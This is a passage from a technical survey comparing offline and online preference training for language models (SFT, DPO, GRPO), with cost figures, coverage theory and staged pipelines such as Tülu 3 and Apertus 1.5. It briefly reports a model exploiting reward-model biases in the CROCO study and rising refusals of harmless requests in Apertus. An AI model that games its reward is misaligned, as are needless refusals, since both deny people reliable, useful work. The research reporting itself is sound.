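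The ranking of the offline methods reversed with model size. SFT was best at 1.5B and 3B but worst at 7B, while SimPO went from last to first. Formatting explains part of this change, because the main score counts an answer only if it appears in the expected form. More flexible scoring of the 7B models' answers puts DPO first with 85.0% and SimPO fourth of five with 81.0%.

The 7B ranking also rests on very little evidence about how much results vary between training runs. A bug made all the early offline runs ignore their random seed, so repeated runs produced identical models. Li fixed the bug and repeated the runs at 1.5B and 3B, but not those at 7B. The 7B models also used LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains small added matrices, although a check at 3B found little difference between LoRA and full training.

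Li worked alone and studied one model family on essentially one task. The larger models left too little hardware for online training, so Li could not test whether it would have kept its lead at 7B. Li also did not test refusals or any other safety behaviour.

### Answers that developers pay for once

DPO's 0.33 GPU-hours cover only the training. Li's compute budget leaves out the compute a model used to write the answers in the pairs, so the actual gap between DPO and online training is smaller than the table shows. The comparison with SFT is unaffected because the solutions came with the dataset.

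Offline preference training often depends on generated answers, as online training does, but a developer can reuse the offline answers. Online answers go out of date with every model update, as Gholipour and colleagues explain. Li's 100 runs of DPO and its variants took about 30 GPU-hours in total. At 2.8 GPU-hours each, 100 online runs would have taken 280 GPU-hours, more than the 235 that Li reports for the entire study, including evaluation.

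Reusing generated answers helps most while developers are still choosing settings, because they may train the same model dozens of times. It helps less in a single final run, and the model may also learn less from old answers than from new ones.

### Faster generation and slightly old answers

Some techniques make generation faster without changing which answers the policy is likely to write. In speculative decoding, a small model proposes the next few tokens and the policy checks them all in one forward pass, which is faster than generating them one at a time. Iso and colleagues used this to cut generation from 133.6 to 87.0 seconds per step, and the whole step from 185.3 to 137.4 seconds. Accuracy rose at almost the same rate as before. The proposals must be quick to produce and good enough for the policy to accept. When the team drew them from repeated sequences of tokens instead of a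 small model, generation slowed to 262.9 seconds.

Scheduling can reduce the waiting. *RollPacker* groups answers by expected length so that short ones do not wait for long ones. Gholipour and colleagues report that RollPacker made training 2.0 to 2.6 times faster while keeping it synchronous.

Asynchronous training generates answers and updates the policy at the same time, which removes the wait. In AReaL, one such system, a weight update interrupts answers in progress, and the updated policy finishes them. Gholipour and colleagues list a 2.77-fold gain in throughput for AReaL. For LlamaRL, which trains on answers from the previous version of the policy, they list training steps that are 10.7 times faster for a 405-billion-parameter model.

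Such figures can include the effect of extra hardware. Iso and colleagues also trained asynchronously, using answers from the model one version earlier. Their step time fell from 185.3 to 75.0 seconds, but they used 16 machines instead of 8. If the steps were the same size, each machine did only about 1.24 times as much work per second.

Semi-online DPO allows a similar overlap. The generating model's weights don't change between updates, so it can answer all the prompts for that interval in parallel. Lanchantin and colleagues expect the benefit to grow as the interval gets longer, but they don't report a measured speed-up.

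Answers from older versions of the model could make training less effective, which would cancel some of the savings. In the logs of *DORA*, where answers could be up to three versions old, answers from the current version were correct 58.9% of the time, compared with 55.6% for those one version old. The gap disappeared among problems of equal difficulty. Harder problems lead to longer answers, which are more likely to be unfinished when the weights change. This comparison measures the quality of the answers, but not what the policy learned from them.

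Limits on the age of answers seem to matter for learning. *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?* (2026) separates the delay while an answer is written from the delay while it waits for the trainer. Controlling both delays gave better results in mathematics than asynchronous training without such a filter, and kept most of the time that asynchronous training saves. Developers can also keep old answers deliberately. One method that Gholipour and colleagues cite mixes new answers with others up to ten steps old, and scored 4.35 points higher than training on the same number of new answers alone.

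Nobody has established how quality falls as answers get older. Gholipour and colleagues found that published results for most systems give a single limit on answer age, and that no two systems had been compared at the same limit. Only 12 of the 80 methods they surveyed were reported to both run faster and learn more from the same amount of generation. A system that produces answers twice as fast may therefore need more or less than half the time to reach a given quality.

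### Agents that search the web

Generation costs more when the model has to use tools as well as write. A deep-research agent, for example, answers a hard question by searching the web, reading pages and searching again. In *OffSeeker*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter agent online with GRPO. Each step covered 128 questions with eight attempts at each, and took 20 to 30 minutes on 64 GPUs. Search fees for 50 steps came to about $350. At $1 per 1,000 searches, that is about seven searches per attempt.

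The search fees were probably a smaller expense than the hardware. Fifty steps at that speed take 1,070 to 1,600 GPU-hours, which even at $1 per GPU-hour would cost at least three times as much as the searches. Zhou and colleagues estimate search fees of more than $2,900 for WebExplorer and more than $4,300 for DeepDive, two other agents. Those estimates assume 15 searches per task, about twice the rate in their own run, but leave out trial runs. Bursts of searches can also exceed a provider's limits and disrupt training.

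Their alternative, OffSeeker, is an agent of the same size that they trained entirely offline, with SFT on 33,000 demonstrations and then DPO on 21,000 pairs. They put its search fees at zero, counting only the training. Other models searched the live web to produce the demonstrations, and the agent made further attempts to supply the pairs. A sample of the team's questions needed an average of 11.2 tool calls each. At that rate, the demonstrations alone would have taken about 370,000 calls, not all of them searches, compared with about 350,000 searches in the online run. The team released its data, so other developers can train on it without repeating the searches.

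OffSeeker performed well for its size. On BrowseComp-ZH, a test of difficult web searches in Chinese, it scored 26.6%, against 25.5% for WebSailor-32B, a larger agent with online training. WebExplorer, an 8-billion-parameter agent also trained online, scored 31.8%. OffSeeker beat WebExplorer on three of the six tests and lost on the other three. The agents learned from different data, so these results do not isolate the effect of online training. The change in an agent's own score after online training also varies widely. On BrowseComp-ZH, the 30-billion-parameter WebSailor-v2 rose from 28.3% to 44.1%, while the 9-billion-parameter DeepDive fell from 15.7% to 15.1%.

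## Does online training give better results than offline training?

Online and offline training can be compared by starting from one model, keeping the prompts and the loss the same, and varying only whether the model writes its training answers before or during training. This is a better test than comparing finished systems, such as the web-search agents, which also learned from different data. In most of these controlled tests, online training gave better results, sometimes by a wide margin, although the answers did not have to come from the very latest version of the model. Researchers disagree about why online training helps, and two studies from 2026 found little or no benefit.

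### The coverage argument

DPO and the last stage of InstructGPT pursue the same goal, so early papers treated them as equivalent in theory. Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, proved that they need different things from the data. Their argument concerns coverage, which measures whether the answers a policy might write have a reasonable chance of appearing in the dataset. If the reference model wrote the answers in the pairs, the data cover a policy when some constant C satisfies

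π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ≤ C for every prompt and answer

DPO and IPO need a C that holds for every possible policy. A policy could put all its probability on a single text, so the reference model would have to give every possible text a probability of at least 1/C. Online reinforcement learning needs C to hold only for policies within a certain KL divergence of the reference model, because its KL penalty keeps the policy within that limit.

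With both online and offline training, the trained policy falls short of the best one by at most an amount proportional to C√ε, where ε is the learned reward's average squared error on answers like those in the data. For the same ε, C can be much smaller with online training.

The proof uses three possible answers, one of which the reference model never writes. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the reference model refuses the bank request 20% of the time, writes the fake text message almost 80% of the time, and writes a script for a fake phone call once in a million attempts, so that no pair contains the script. With a reward of 1 for refusing and 0 for either kind of fraud, and β at 0.1, the best policy again refuses more than 99.9% of the time.

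Suppose the reward implied by DPO is 0.05 too low for both the refusal and the text message. Each answer is then 0.61 times as likely as under the best policy, and the other 39% of the probability goes to the phone script. The difference between their rewards is still correct, so the DPO loss is as low as the best policy's.

A separate reward model has not seen a phone script either. But even if it wrongly gives the script a 1, the same score as a refusal, the online policy hardly ever writes it:

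| Answer | In the pairs? | Reference model | A policy the DPO loss permits | Online policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | Yes, preferred | 20% | 61% | 99.98% |
| Fake text message | Yes, rejected | 80% | 0.01% | 0.02% |
| Fake phone script | No | 0.0001% | 39% | 0.0005% |

The larger the reward model's mistake, the less the online policy is protected. If the reward model gave the script a score of 2, the online policy would write it about 10% of the time. Song and colleagues therefore assume that all scores stay between −R′ and R′, which limits the KL divergence to 2R′/β. This assumption is realistic because developers often clip or normalise scores, but the limit can be loose. For example, it is 20 when R′ is 1 and β is 0.1.

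The DPO policy in the table is also a worst case that training may never reach. Song and colleagues give an example in which the best answer is missing from the data, and DPO correctly raises its probability while lowering the probability of both answers in the pairs.

### Testing the argument with unlabelled answers

If DPO's main weakness is poor control of the KL divergence, measuring that divergence on fresh answers should help, even if nobody scores them. Song and colleagues tested this with Hybrid Preference Optimization (HyPO), which applies the DPO loss to a fixed set of pairs and adds a KL penalty computed on answers the policy writes during training. They trained two Pythia models to summarise Reddit posts, with three runs for each setting, and GPT-4 judged the summaries:

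| Model | Method | Win rate | KL divergence from the reference model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1.4B | DPO | 42.2% | 44.9 |
| Pythia 1.4B | HyPO | 46.4% | 27.1 |
| Pythia 2.8B | DPO | 44.4% | 69.0 |
| Pythia 2.8B | HyPO | 50.5% | 49.0 |

The extra penalty reduced the divergence by 29–40% and raised the win rate by 4 to 6 points, though the smaller model's results varied by about 2.5 points between runs. Training Llama 3 8B Instruct raised its length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 26.0% to 28.4% with DPO and to 30.7% with HyPO. Song and colleagues note that HyPO's win rate on summaries was still below the one PPO reached in earlier work. Better control of the divergence therefore seems to explain only part of online training's advantage.

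### Other comparisons from 2024

Song and colleagues report that online PPO outperformed offline DPO in a study by Xu and colleagues, one of several comparisons of online and offline training made around the same time. Xu and colleagues argued that DPO can produce any policy that RLHF can, as well as some undesirable ones that RLHF rules out. In their example, DPO's implied reward could be arbitrarily wrong, but Song and colleagues reached a similar conclusion even when it was nearly right on answers like those in the data.

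*Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (Google DeepMind, 2024) also reports a clear advantage for online methods. In its experiments, neither the coverage nor the quality of the offline data could convincingly explain the gap by itself. Policies trained offline were better than those trained online at telling which of two answers people prefer but worse at writing answers, so lower error on preference pairs is a poor guide to how well a model writes.

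*Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data* (2024) points to two features that successful methods share: training on the policy's own answers and lowering the probability of bad answers. Both make training "mode-seeking", meaning the policy concentrates on some of the good answers instead of spreading its probability over everything in the data. Offline DPO lowers the probability of bad answers but does not train on fresh samples from the policy. According to Song and colleagues' summary of the results, combining the two features worked best.

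### Offline, semi-online and online DPO

Lanchantin and colleagues ran the most direct comparison in 2025, by varying *s*, the number of updates between refreshes of the model that generates the answers. Every run started from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. The everyday requests came from WildChat, a collection of conversations with ChatGPT, and the reward model Athene-RM-8B scored the answers to them. A verifier checked the answers to mathematics problems.

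The table gives accuracy on two sets of mathematics problems and scores on two tests of everyday requests, AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard, with GPT-4o as the judge. (The paper's main results table appears to swap two column headings, so the AlpacaEval figures here follow its later table.)

| Training | Math500 | NuminaMath | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 47.4 | 33.9 | 32.0 | 27.8 |
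| Offline DPO | 53.7 | 36.4 | 39.4 | 38.2 |
| Semi-online DPO, *s* = 100 | 58.9 | 39.3 | Unstable | Unstable |
| Semi-online DPO, *s* = 10 | 57.2 | 39.4 | 61.1 | 43.0 |
| Semi-online DPO, *s* = 5 | Not run | Not run | 58.5 | 49.8 |
| Online DPO, *s* = 1 | 58.7 | 39.6 | 62.8 | 50.4 |
| GRPO | 58.1 | 38.8 | 59.1 | 54.3 |

Offline DPO achieved a little over half of online DPO's improvement on Math500 but only about a quarter on AlpacaEval. The choice between DPO and GRPO mattered much less than whether the generating model's weights were updated during training. The differences among the online and semi-online runs are too small to rank them reliably, because the margins of error account for variation in the tests but not between training runs.

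In the mathematics comparison, the runs differed in their reference model as well as in the age of the answers. The online and semi-online DPO runs updated the reference model along with the generating model, while the offline run kept the original reference. The KL penalty therefore held the offline policy closer to its starting point. This difference cannot account for the whole advantage of online training, because the gap was larger on everyday requests, where all the runs kept the original reference.

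How often the generating model needs new weights depends on the task. In mathematics, refreshing the weights every 100 updates worked as well as refreshing them after every update. For everyday requests, training was too unstable with a refresh every 100 updates, but a refresh every 5 or 10 gave results similar to fully online training. Part of the reason may be that the mathematics runs drew on more than 250,000 problems, while the everyday runs used only 1,000 prompts. One pass through those prompts took 32 updates, so with a refresh every 100 updates, the same copy of the model would have answered each prompt about three times before its weights changed.

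Frequent refreshing can also make training unstable. When the team left the reference model unchanged in online mathematics training, the answers became extremely short and the validation reward fell. Early in training, short answers were more often correct than long ones, which may have started the decline. DPO runs sometimes diverged suddenly, so the team adjusted the optimizer to prevent this.

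Even in stable training runs on mathematics, online and semi-online training made the policy's next-token choices much more predictable. Adding a reward for variety did not reliably prevent this. A policy that varies less has fewer chances to find a better answer.

### Online training reinforces only what the model samples

The KL penalty discourages an online policy from giving answers that the reference model rarely gives, whether they are good or bad. Suppose refusing is the right response to a prompt, but the reference model refuses only once in a million attempts. If the reward is 1 for refusing and 0 for anything else, and the weight on the KL penalty, β, is 0.1, the optimal policy multiplies the odds of refusing by about 22,000 but still refuses only about 2% of the time.

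In practice, the policy may never get that far, because it can learn only from answers it has written. GRPO also needs a mixture of scores within a group. If the policy writes eight answers to each prompt and all desired answers score 1 while the others score 0, the proportion of useful groups falls quickly as the desired answer becomes rarer:

| Probability of the desired answer | Groups with mixed scores | Groups needed, on average, to get a useful one |
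|---|---|---|
| 50% | 99% | 1 |
| 10% | 57% | 2 |
| 1% | 8% | 13 |
| 0.1% | 0.8% | 125 |

Offline training does not have this problem. If the preferred answer in a pair is a refusal, the model trains on that refusal in every pass through the data, no matter how unlikely it is to write one itself.

Could this limit explain a real failure of online training? In *Context-Grounding Gains Are Mediated by Pre-existing Machinery*, Gupta and Gupta (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model to follow the prompt when it contradicts what the model has memorised, for example when a passage names Lyon as the capital of France. They tested each version of the model on 1,089 facts that the starting model knew, each paired with a passage that contradicted it. The score is the share of answers that followed the passage, counting only those that gave either the passage's answer or the memorised one.

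| Training | What the training used | Score |
|---|---|---|
| None | Starting model | 55.8% |
| GRPO | Ordinary questions, with a reward for correct answers | 56.9% |
| GRPO | Conflicting passages, with a reward for the passage's answer | 56.6% |
| SFT | Mostly demonstrations with conflicting passages | 62.0% |
| DPO | Pairs from ConFiQA, a dataset of such conflicts | 64.6% |

Three other versions of GRPO gained between 0.4 and 3.6 points, but the largest gain shrank to 1.7 points when averaged over four runs. On questions from ConFiQA itself, DPO raised the score from 58.6% to 96.4%, with similar gains in four other models.

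These results do not show that online training caused the difference, because Gupta and Gupta compared whole recipes that also differed in data, rewards and amount of training. Four of the five GRPO versions used questions without conflicts and did not directly reward following a conflicting passage, whereas DPO trained the model to do exactly that. The second GRPO version is the fairest comparison with DPO because it rewarded giving the passage's answer, but it had only one training run. GRPO did improve what most of its rewards measured. For example, the first version in the table raised a score for overlap with the correct answer from 0.44 to 0.56 on ordinary questions.

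The desired behaviour was not always rare. On the test questions, at least one of eight sampled answers gave the passage's answer 98% of the time, compared with only 38% on the training questions. In 61% of the groups of eight answers to training questions, all eight earned the same score.

Gupta and Gupta first fine-tuned the model on 200 demonstrations to test whether GRPO was held back because the model rarely sampled answers from the passage. The share of training questions with at least one such answer rose from 38% to 45%, and the test score rose by 2.3 points. GRPO then added only 0.1 points. But about 62% of groups still had equal scores, so the demonstrations had not removed the obstacle. The experiment doesn't show whether GRPO would do better if more groups had mixed scores.

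### An online run that did worse

*CROCO* (Zhang, Basirat and Elliott, 2026) compared offline and online DPO using the same reward model. The study trained the multilingual model EuroLLM-9B and tested it on seven Danish datasets. In the offline run, the model generated 64 answers to each prompt before training. The highest-scoring answer became the preferred one, and an answer scoring about two standard deviations below the average became the rejected one. In the online run, the model generated 16 answers to each prompt during training.

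Offline DPO raised the average test score by about 0.6 points after 200 updates and kept the gain. Online DPO stayed within 0.2 points of the starting score and varied more during training. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the online policy learned to exploit the reward model's biases because it was continually trained on that model's scores for its own latest answers. They call the result suggestive because it covers one language and one online method with fewer answers per prompt.

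Using an outside reward model does not always cause this problem. Lanchantin and colleagues also used one, and online DPO nearly doubled the starting model's AlpacaEval score. The type of test may matter more. AlpacaEval measures how much a judge likes an answer, which is close to what a reward model scores. The Danish tests measured skills such as reading comprehension and knowledge, which training for a higher reward may not improve. In Lanchantin and colleagues' experiments, online training on everyday requests lowered accuracy in mathematics.

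Zhang and colleagues also cite a result by Pan and colleagues that online DPO behaves like SFT on the preferred answers. Pan and colleagues assume that these answers are fixed, so their result does not cover the Danish experiment, in which the policy generated its own.

Zhang and colleagues separately tested whether offline DPO works better with the model's own answers. When EuroLLM-9B trained in several languages on its own answers, its scores in seven languages rose by an average of 0.4 points. With answers from aya-3B, a smaller model, the average gain was 0.2, though the Danish result was better than with its own answers. They attribute the advantage to who wrote the answers, not to their quality. But the reward model also gave aya-3B's answers lower scores, so quality could explain at least part of the small difference.

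### How online training can help without new information

RLHF usually trains the reward model on the same preference pairs that DPO could use directly. The policy's new answers add no human judgements, and the reward model can at best preserve the information in the pairs. It is therefore not obvious why training the policy on new answers scored by a reward model should work better than DPO.

In *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) prove that online RLHF and offline DPO produce the same policy under two ideal conditions: the reward model and the policy can represent the same set of rewards, and training finds the exact optimum at each step. This holds no matter how much of the answer space the data cover. The result does not contradict Song and colleagues, whose guarantee for online training assumes a limit on the reward model's scores that DPO's implied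 reward does not have.

The team then compared the two approaches on the same task of summarising Reddit posts. Both used the DPO loss, to rule out differences between optimizers, and the policies and the reward model started from the same SFT model. The offline version trained on human preference pairs. In the version they call online, the policy wrote 25 summaries of each post, and the reward model picked the best and worst as a new pair.

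The second version won more often with GPT-4o as the judge, even with the same number of updates. A further round of this training also improved a policy already trained with offline DPO, without any new human judgements. The policy seems to have generated its summaries before each round rather than after every update, so this training is closer to semi-online DPO with very rare refreshes than to fully online DPO.

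Swamy and colleagues tested several explanations:

| Possible explanation | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| DPO controls the distance from the reference model poorly | Use the same KL term for both versions | The gap remained |
| More training answers make the optimisation easier | Nearly triple the number of prompts | Almost no improvement |
| Reward models make better use of varied data | Use only pairs written by the SFT model and labelled by GPT-4o | A round after offline DPO still helped |
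| Reward models judge new answers more accurately | Compare a separate reward model with the reward implied by DPO | The separate model was more accurate, even on familiar kinds of answers |

The third test also shows that results depend on which model generated the answers. When the offline pairs came from the SFT model, offline DPO did about as well as one round of training on newly scored answers from that model. Online training did better only when the policy generated new answers after DPO had updated it.

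Swamy and colleagues favour the explanation that judging an answer is often simpler than writing one. They compare this to a maze, where a person can judge a route by checking that it reaches the goal without crossing a wall, but finding a route requires knowing which way to turn at every junction. If neural networks learn simple rules from fewer examples, a reward model can learn more from the same pairs than a policy can. Reinforcement learning then only has to find a policy that does well under the simple rule the reward model has learned, instead of searching through all possible policies.

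The evidence for this on summaries is indirect. A reward model much smaller than the policy chose the best of several summaries nearly as well as one the same size as the policy, and a much larger one did no better. This suggests that the rule for judging a summary is simple enough for a small model to learn.

The explanation accounts for only part of the results of other experiments. Lanchantin and colleagues' offline runs also benefited from a simple rule, because a verifier or reward model had already scored the starting model's answers. They still did much worse than runs that refreshed the generating model every 10 updates. A good scorer therefore seems most useful when it keeps scoring new answers as the policy changes. This fits the extra round in Swamy and colleagues' experiment, but not the Danish result, where new scores from the same reward model brought no gain.

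The conflicting-passage experiment is harder to explain with Swamy and colleagues' argument. Checking whether an answer matches a passage is very simple, yet the GRPO run with that reward barely improved. The argument assumes that reinforcement learning will find the best policy for the reward, but training may not get enough information to do so if most groups contain eight answers with the same score. A weak starting model may face the same difficulty. This could be why online training beat SFT and DPO on Li's 1.5-billion-parameter model but not on the 0.5-billion-parameter one, although Li did not test this.

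## In what order are the stages run, and what does each add?

Most published pipelines begin with SFT, but developers differ on what comes next. Some train on preference pairs and finish with reinforcement learning against a verifier. Others swap those two stages, return to SFT halfway through, or end with distillation. The order matters because each stage starts from the weights the previous one produced, and often trains on answers the model generated with those weights.

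### Why SFT usually comes first

DPO changes probabilities relative to the reference model, so it helps if the reference gives good answers a reasonable probability. Suppose a pretrained model clearly refuses the bank request only 0.001% of the time, because it usually continues the text in some other way. A log-ratio of +5 makes the refusal 148 times as likely, which is still only 0.15%. If SFT first raises the refusal rate to 0.5%, the same log-ratio raises it to 74%.

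SFT also improves the preference pairs. Developers often sample both responses from the model they are about to train, and a model that has only been pretrained would mostly produce pairs in which neither response answers the request.

Online training can reinforce only the good answers that the model already writes. If SFT raises the share of good answers from 1% to 10%, then about seven times as many of GRPO's groups of eight answers will contain both good and bad answers, which GRPO needs in order to learn from a group.

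SFT is not always necessary. The developers of DeepSeek-R1-Zero trained it from a pretrained model using reinforcement learning alone. But according to Hugging Face, they first fine-tuned DeepSeek-R1 on a small set of long worked solutions to give reinforcement learning a stable starting point.

### What happens without SFT

Saeidi, Verma and colleagues (2024), in *Insights into Alignment*, tested whether offline preference methods need SFT. One such method, CPO (Contrastive Preference Optimization), combines a pairwise loss without a reference model with the SFT loss on the preferred answer. The researchers trained Mistral-7B, a pretrained model, on about 63,000 pairs from UltraFeedback, either directly or after SFT on UltraChat, a dataset of 200,000 synthetic conversations. GPT-4 scored the models' answers to MT-Bench, a set of 160 questions, from 0 to 10.

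| Method | With SFT first | Without SFT | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 6.75 | 4.92 | −1.83 |
| IPO | 6.18 | 3.11 | −3.07 |
| KTO | 6.65 | 6.10 | −0.55 |
| CPO | 6.40 | 6.06 | −0.34 |

The loss functions may explain the pattern, though Saeidi and colleagues did not test this. KTO and CPO penalise a fall in the good answer's probability, while DPO and IPO do not. The models without SFT were also trained on 200,000 fewer conversations, so the scores reflect the amount of training as well as the order of the stages.

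Skipping SFT raised scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge. The four methods scored between 62.3% and 63.1% without SFT and between 59.1% and 59.9% with it. SFT helped the model hold a conversation but may have slightly reduced its accuracy on factual questions.

### How much SFT is enough

The best amount of SFT depends on the next stage. In *From SFT to RL*, Li, Yu and Wang (2026) trained the 4-billion-parameter model Qwen3-4B to find security flaws in C and C++ code. Each test item paired flawed code with its repaired version. The main score was the share of attempts in which the model found the flaw in the first version and recognised that it was gone from the second.

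One experiment varied how many passes SFT made over its data before the next stage began. Going from one pass to five raised the score after DPO by a relative 34.9% and the score after ORPO by a relative 14.5%. ORPO did better than DPO after one pass of SFT, but DPO overtook it with more passes. Some of these gains carry over from SFT, since the extra passes also improved the starting model.

GRPO also did much worse without SFT, but its final performance was 9.1% lower in relative terms after five passes of SFT than after three. The share of items that the model solved at least once in eight attempts also fell sharply. Li and colleagues attribute this to the model imitating its demonstrations too closely, so that it samples fewer alternatives for GRPO to compare.

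The best version of each method scored as follows:

| Training | Score |
|---|---|
| None beyond the starting model | 7.5% |
| SFT | 15.0% |
| SFT, then ORPO | 15.1% |
| SFT, then DPO | 16.9% |
| SFT, then GRPO | 21.1% |

SFT added the most in this pipeline. GRPO came second but used far more compute, about 384 GPU-hours compared with about 16 for SFT and preference training. The study covered only one small model and one narrow task, so there is little reason to expect that three passes would be right elsewhere. It does show that developers cannot safely choose the SFT checkpoint by its own test score, because the checkpoint that suits DPO may be too rigid for GRPO.

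### Tülu 3: preferences, then verifiers

*Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024) describes one of the first pipelines with fully published data, code and intermediate models. The team at the Allen Institute for AI started from pretrained Llama 3.1 models and ran SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in that order.

SFT used 939,344 prompts with answers. About 111,000 of them (12%) concerned safety, including disguised harmful requests and questions the model should decline for other reasons.

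The DPO stage used 271,409 pairs for the 8-billion-parameter model and 334,302 for the 70-billion-parameter one. To make most of these pairs, the team took answers from four models and had GPT-4o rate each for helpfulness, honesty, truthfulness and instruction-following. The highest-rated answer became the preferred one, and a randomly chosen lower-rated answer became the rejected one. In 19,444 pairs, one answer came from Tülu's own SFT model. In an earlier test, a dataset that included such answers had produced better results than one written entirely by other models.

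Lambert and colleagues also tried PPO with a reward model for this stage. It scored slightly below DPO and took about 28 hours on two machines, while DPO took 4 hours on one. They did little to tune either the reward model or PPO, so the result is better evidence of how much compute PPO needs than of how well it can perform.

The last stage used 29,946 prompts, half of them mathematics problems and half instructions that a program can check, such as a required number of paragraphs. It included no safety prompts. PPO trained the policy with a reward of 10 for a correct answer and 0 for any other.

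| Model and test | After SFT | After DPO | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, competition mathematics | 31.5 | 42.0 | 43.7 |
| 8B, AlpacaEval 2 | 12.4 | 33.5 | 34.5 |
| 8B, average of all tests | 60.6 | 64.7 | 65.1 |
| 8B, safety | 93.1 | 87.2 | 85.5 |
| 70B, average of all tests | 72.6 | 76.2 | 76.2 |
| 70B, safety | 94.4 | 89.0 | 88.3 |
| 405B, average of all tests | 77.5 | 79.6 | 80.7 |
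| 405B, safety | 87.7 | 85.5 | 86.7 |

DPO brought most of the improvement after SFT, especially in a judge's preference for the answers. Reinforcement learning added little to the overall averages but helped in the areas it targeted. For the largest model, DPO lowered the competition mathematics score from 63.4 to 59.9, and reinforcement learning then raised it to 67.3.

The safety score, an average over six tests, fell after DPO at every model size while the overall average rose, so a developer who watched only the overall average would have missed the decline. Reinforcement learning lowered the safety score slightly further in the two smaller models and raised it in the largest. Even after both declines, the 8B model scored 85.5, about ten points above Meta's chat version of the same Llama model.

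These figures measure what each stage added to the stages before it, so they don't measure what it would have added in a different order. Scores on these same tests also helped the team choose its preference data and final checkpoints, so some of the later gains may reflect that selection.

### Olmo 3: one base model, several routes

*Olmo 3* (2025) describes a later model family from the same institute as Tülu 3. Its Think model, which reasons at length before it answers, and its Instruct model, which is meant for conversation, both follow Tülu 3's order of SFT, preference training and then reinforcement learning. *Represented but misread* (2026) confirms that the 7-billion-parameter versions of both start from the same pretrained model. A third model, RL-Zero, goes directly from that pretrained model to reinforcement learning. Researchers can therefore compare released models that share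 a starting point but went through different stages, although their training data also differ.

The preference data for the Instruct model are large enough that another team built its own preference stage on them. In *Apertus 1.5*, Xu, Turki and colleagues (2026) kept 245,898 of the prompts after filtering and replaced the original answers with newly generated ones.

For the Think model, the Olmo team used delta learning, which is based on the hypothesis that the gap in quality between a pair's two answers drives the improvement, rather than the quality of either one. This seems to contradict Pan and colleagues, who found that a wider gap added little when the preferred answer stayed the same. The rule that Xu and colleagues adopted cannot settle the question because it pairs the highest-scoring answer with the lowest-scoring one, which gives both a good preferred answer and a wide gap.

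### Apertus 1.5: verifiers, then preferences

Apertus is a family of open models from ETH Zurich, EPFL and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre. Version 1.5, from 2026, moves reinforcement learning with verifiers ahead of DPO. The 8-billion-parameter model went through these stages:

| Stage | Data | Source of the training signal |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | About 3.7 million text conversations, plus images and audio | Demonstrations |
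| Reinforcement learning | 349,300 prompts, about 1 million attempts | Verifiers for mathematics, code, instructions and other tasks |
| Online DPO | 242,688 prompts, 12 answers each | A judge model's score for helpfulness |
| Self-distillation | 8,354 safety prompts | Written feedback based on the project's charter |

After the first round of SFT, the model went through another round on long documents before reinforcement learning, because the first had badly damaged its ability to find information in long inputs. Its score on one test of this ability fell from 54.8 to 8.3, and the extra round restored much of the loss.

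The last stage resembles on-policy distillation, except that the model acts as its own teacher. The model answers a prompt, and a judge reads the answer alongside the Apertus charter, a published statement of the principles that the model should follow. The judge then writes advice on how to improve the answer. Adding this advice to the prompt changes the probability that the model gives to each token in its original answer. Training moves the model towards giving these new probabilities without the advice.

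For instance, if the judge's advice is that the bank request is a fraud, the model may give "Dear", which opens the fake message, a much lower probability on the second reading. Training then makes "Dear" less likely even without the advice.

The 8B model's scores after each stage are below. BBQ tests for social stereotypes, and ToxiGen uses toxic statements about groups of people.

| Test | SFT | Reinforcement learning | DPO | Self-distillation |
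|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checkable instructions (IFEval) | 80.2 | 85.8 | 89.6 | 90.0 |
| Competition mathematics (MATH) | 35.2 | 39.7 | 44.6 | 41.4 |
| AlpacaEval | 20.0 | 20.6 | 32.7 | 42.7 |
| BBQ | 62.9 | 67.4 | 67.8 | 67.6 |
| ToxiGen | 53.8 | 73.3 | 81.9 | 81.7 |
| Adherence to the charter | 33.4 | 34.3 | 56.8 | 66.7 |
| Average of 37 development tests | 47.3 | 49.3 | 54.8 | 55.0 |

DPO again contributed the most after SFT, although it now came later. Self-distillation increased adherence to the charter and a judge's preference for the answers, but somewhat reduced accuracy in mathematics. In that last stage, the average score fell from 52.6 to 51.7 on six tests that the team had set aside during development.

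The safety results are not comparable with Tülu 3's, although they look better. BBQ and ToxiGen test for bias and toxic language, so a model can improve on both without becoming better at refusing dangerous requests. The biggest rise on ToxiGen came during reinforcement learning, whose listed prompts covered subjects such as mathematics, code and legal exams. The model became more cautious during DPO and self-distillation, but Xu and colleagues report that its refusals of harmless requests that resemble harmful ones rose sharply in these stages.

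### Does the order of preferences and verifiers matter?

No experiment here compares both orders on the same model with the same data. Xu and colleagues came closest. They trained the 8B model along several paths from one SFT checkpoint and measured how well it followed instructions. Multi-IF tests instruction following across several turns of a conversation.

| Training after SFT | IFEval | Multi-IF |
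|---|---|---|
| None | 80.2 | 74.0 |
| Offline DPO | 80.0 | 77.2 |
| Online DPO | 86.1 | 81.4 |
| Reinforcement learning | 85.8 | 83.0 |
| Reinforcement learning, then online DPO | 89.6 | 84.5 |

Online DPO alone did about as well as reinforcement learning, even though its judge scored answers for helpfulness and no program checked the constraints. Using both stages did better than using either one alone. The table has no row for online DPO followed by reinforcement learning, so it shows that the stages complement each other but not which should come first. The two DPO rows also differ in more than timing, since the offline answers came from 24 other models and a different judge scored them.

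The 70B model's results give a more practical reason for putting preference training last. Reinforcement learning shortened the model's average conversational answer from 367 tokens to 253. Preference training then lengthened it to 495 and raised the AlpacaEval score from 25.9 to 59.4, while scores for following instructions fell by no more than a point. A later preference stage can thus repair style that reinforcement learning has damaged. In the largest Tülu 3 model, by contrast, reinforcement learning restored mathematical ability that DPO had weakened. A sensible order may therefore depend on which side effect the developer most needs to undo.

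Errors in running a stage can also be mistaken for effects of the stage itself. Self-distillation at first harmed the 70B model's mathematics and other skills, so the team left it out of the release. They later traced the damage to tokenizer settings that did not match those of the DPO stage. After they corrected the settings, self-distillation raised adherence to the charter by 2.4% and changed most other scores only slightly.

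### Merging and repeating stages

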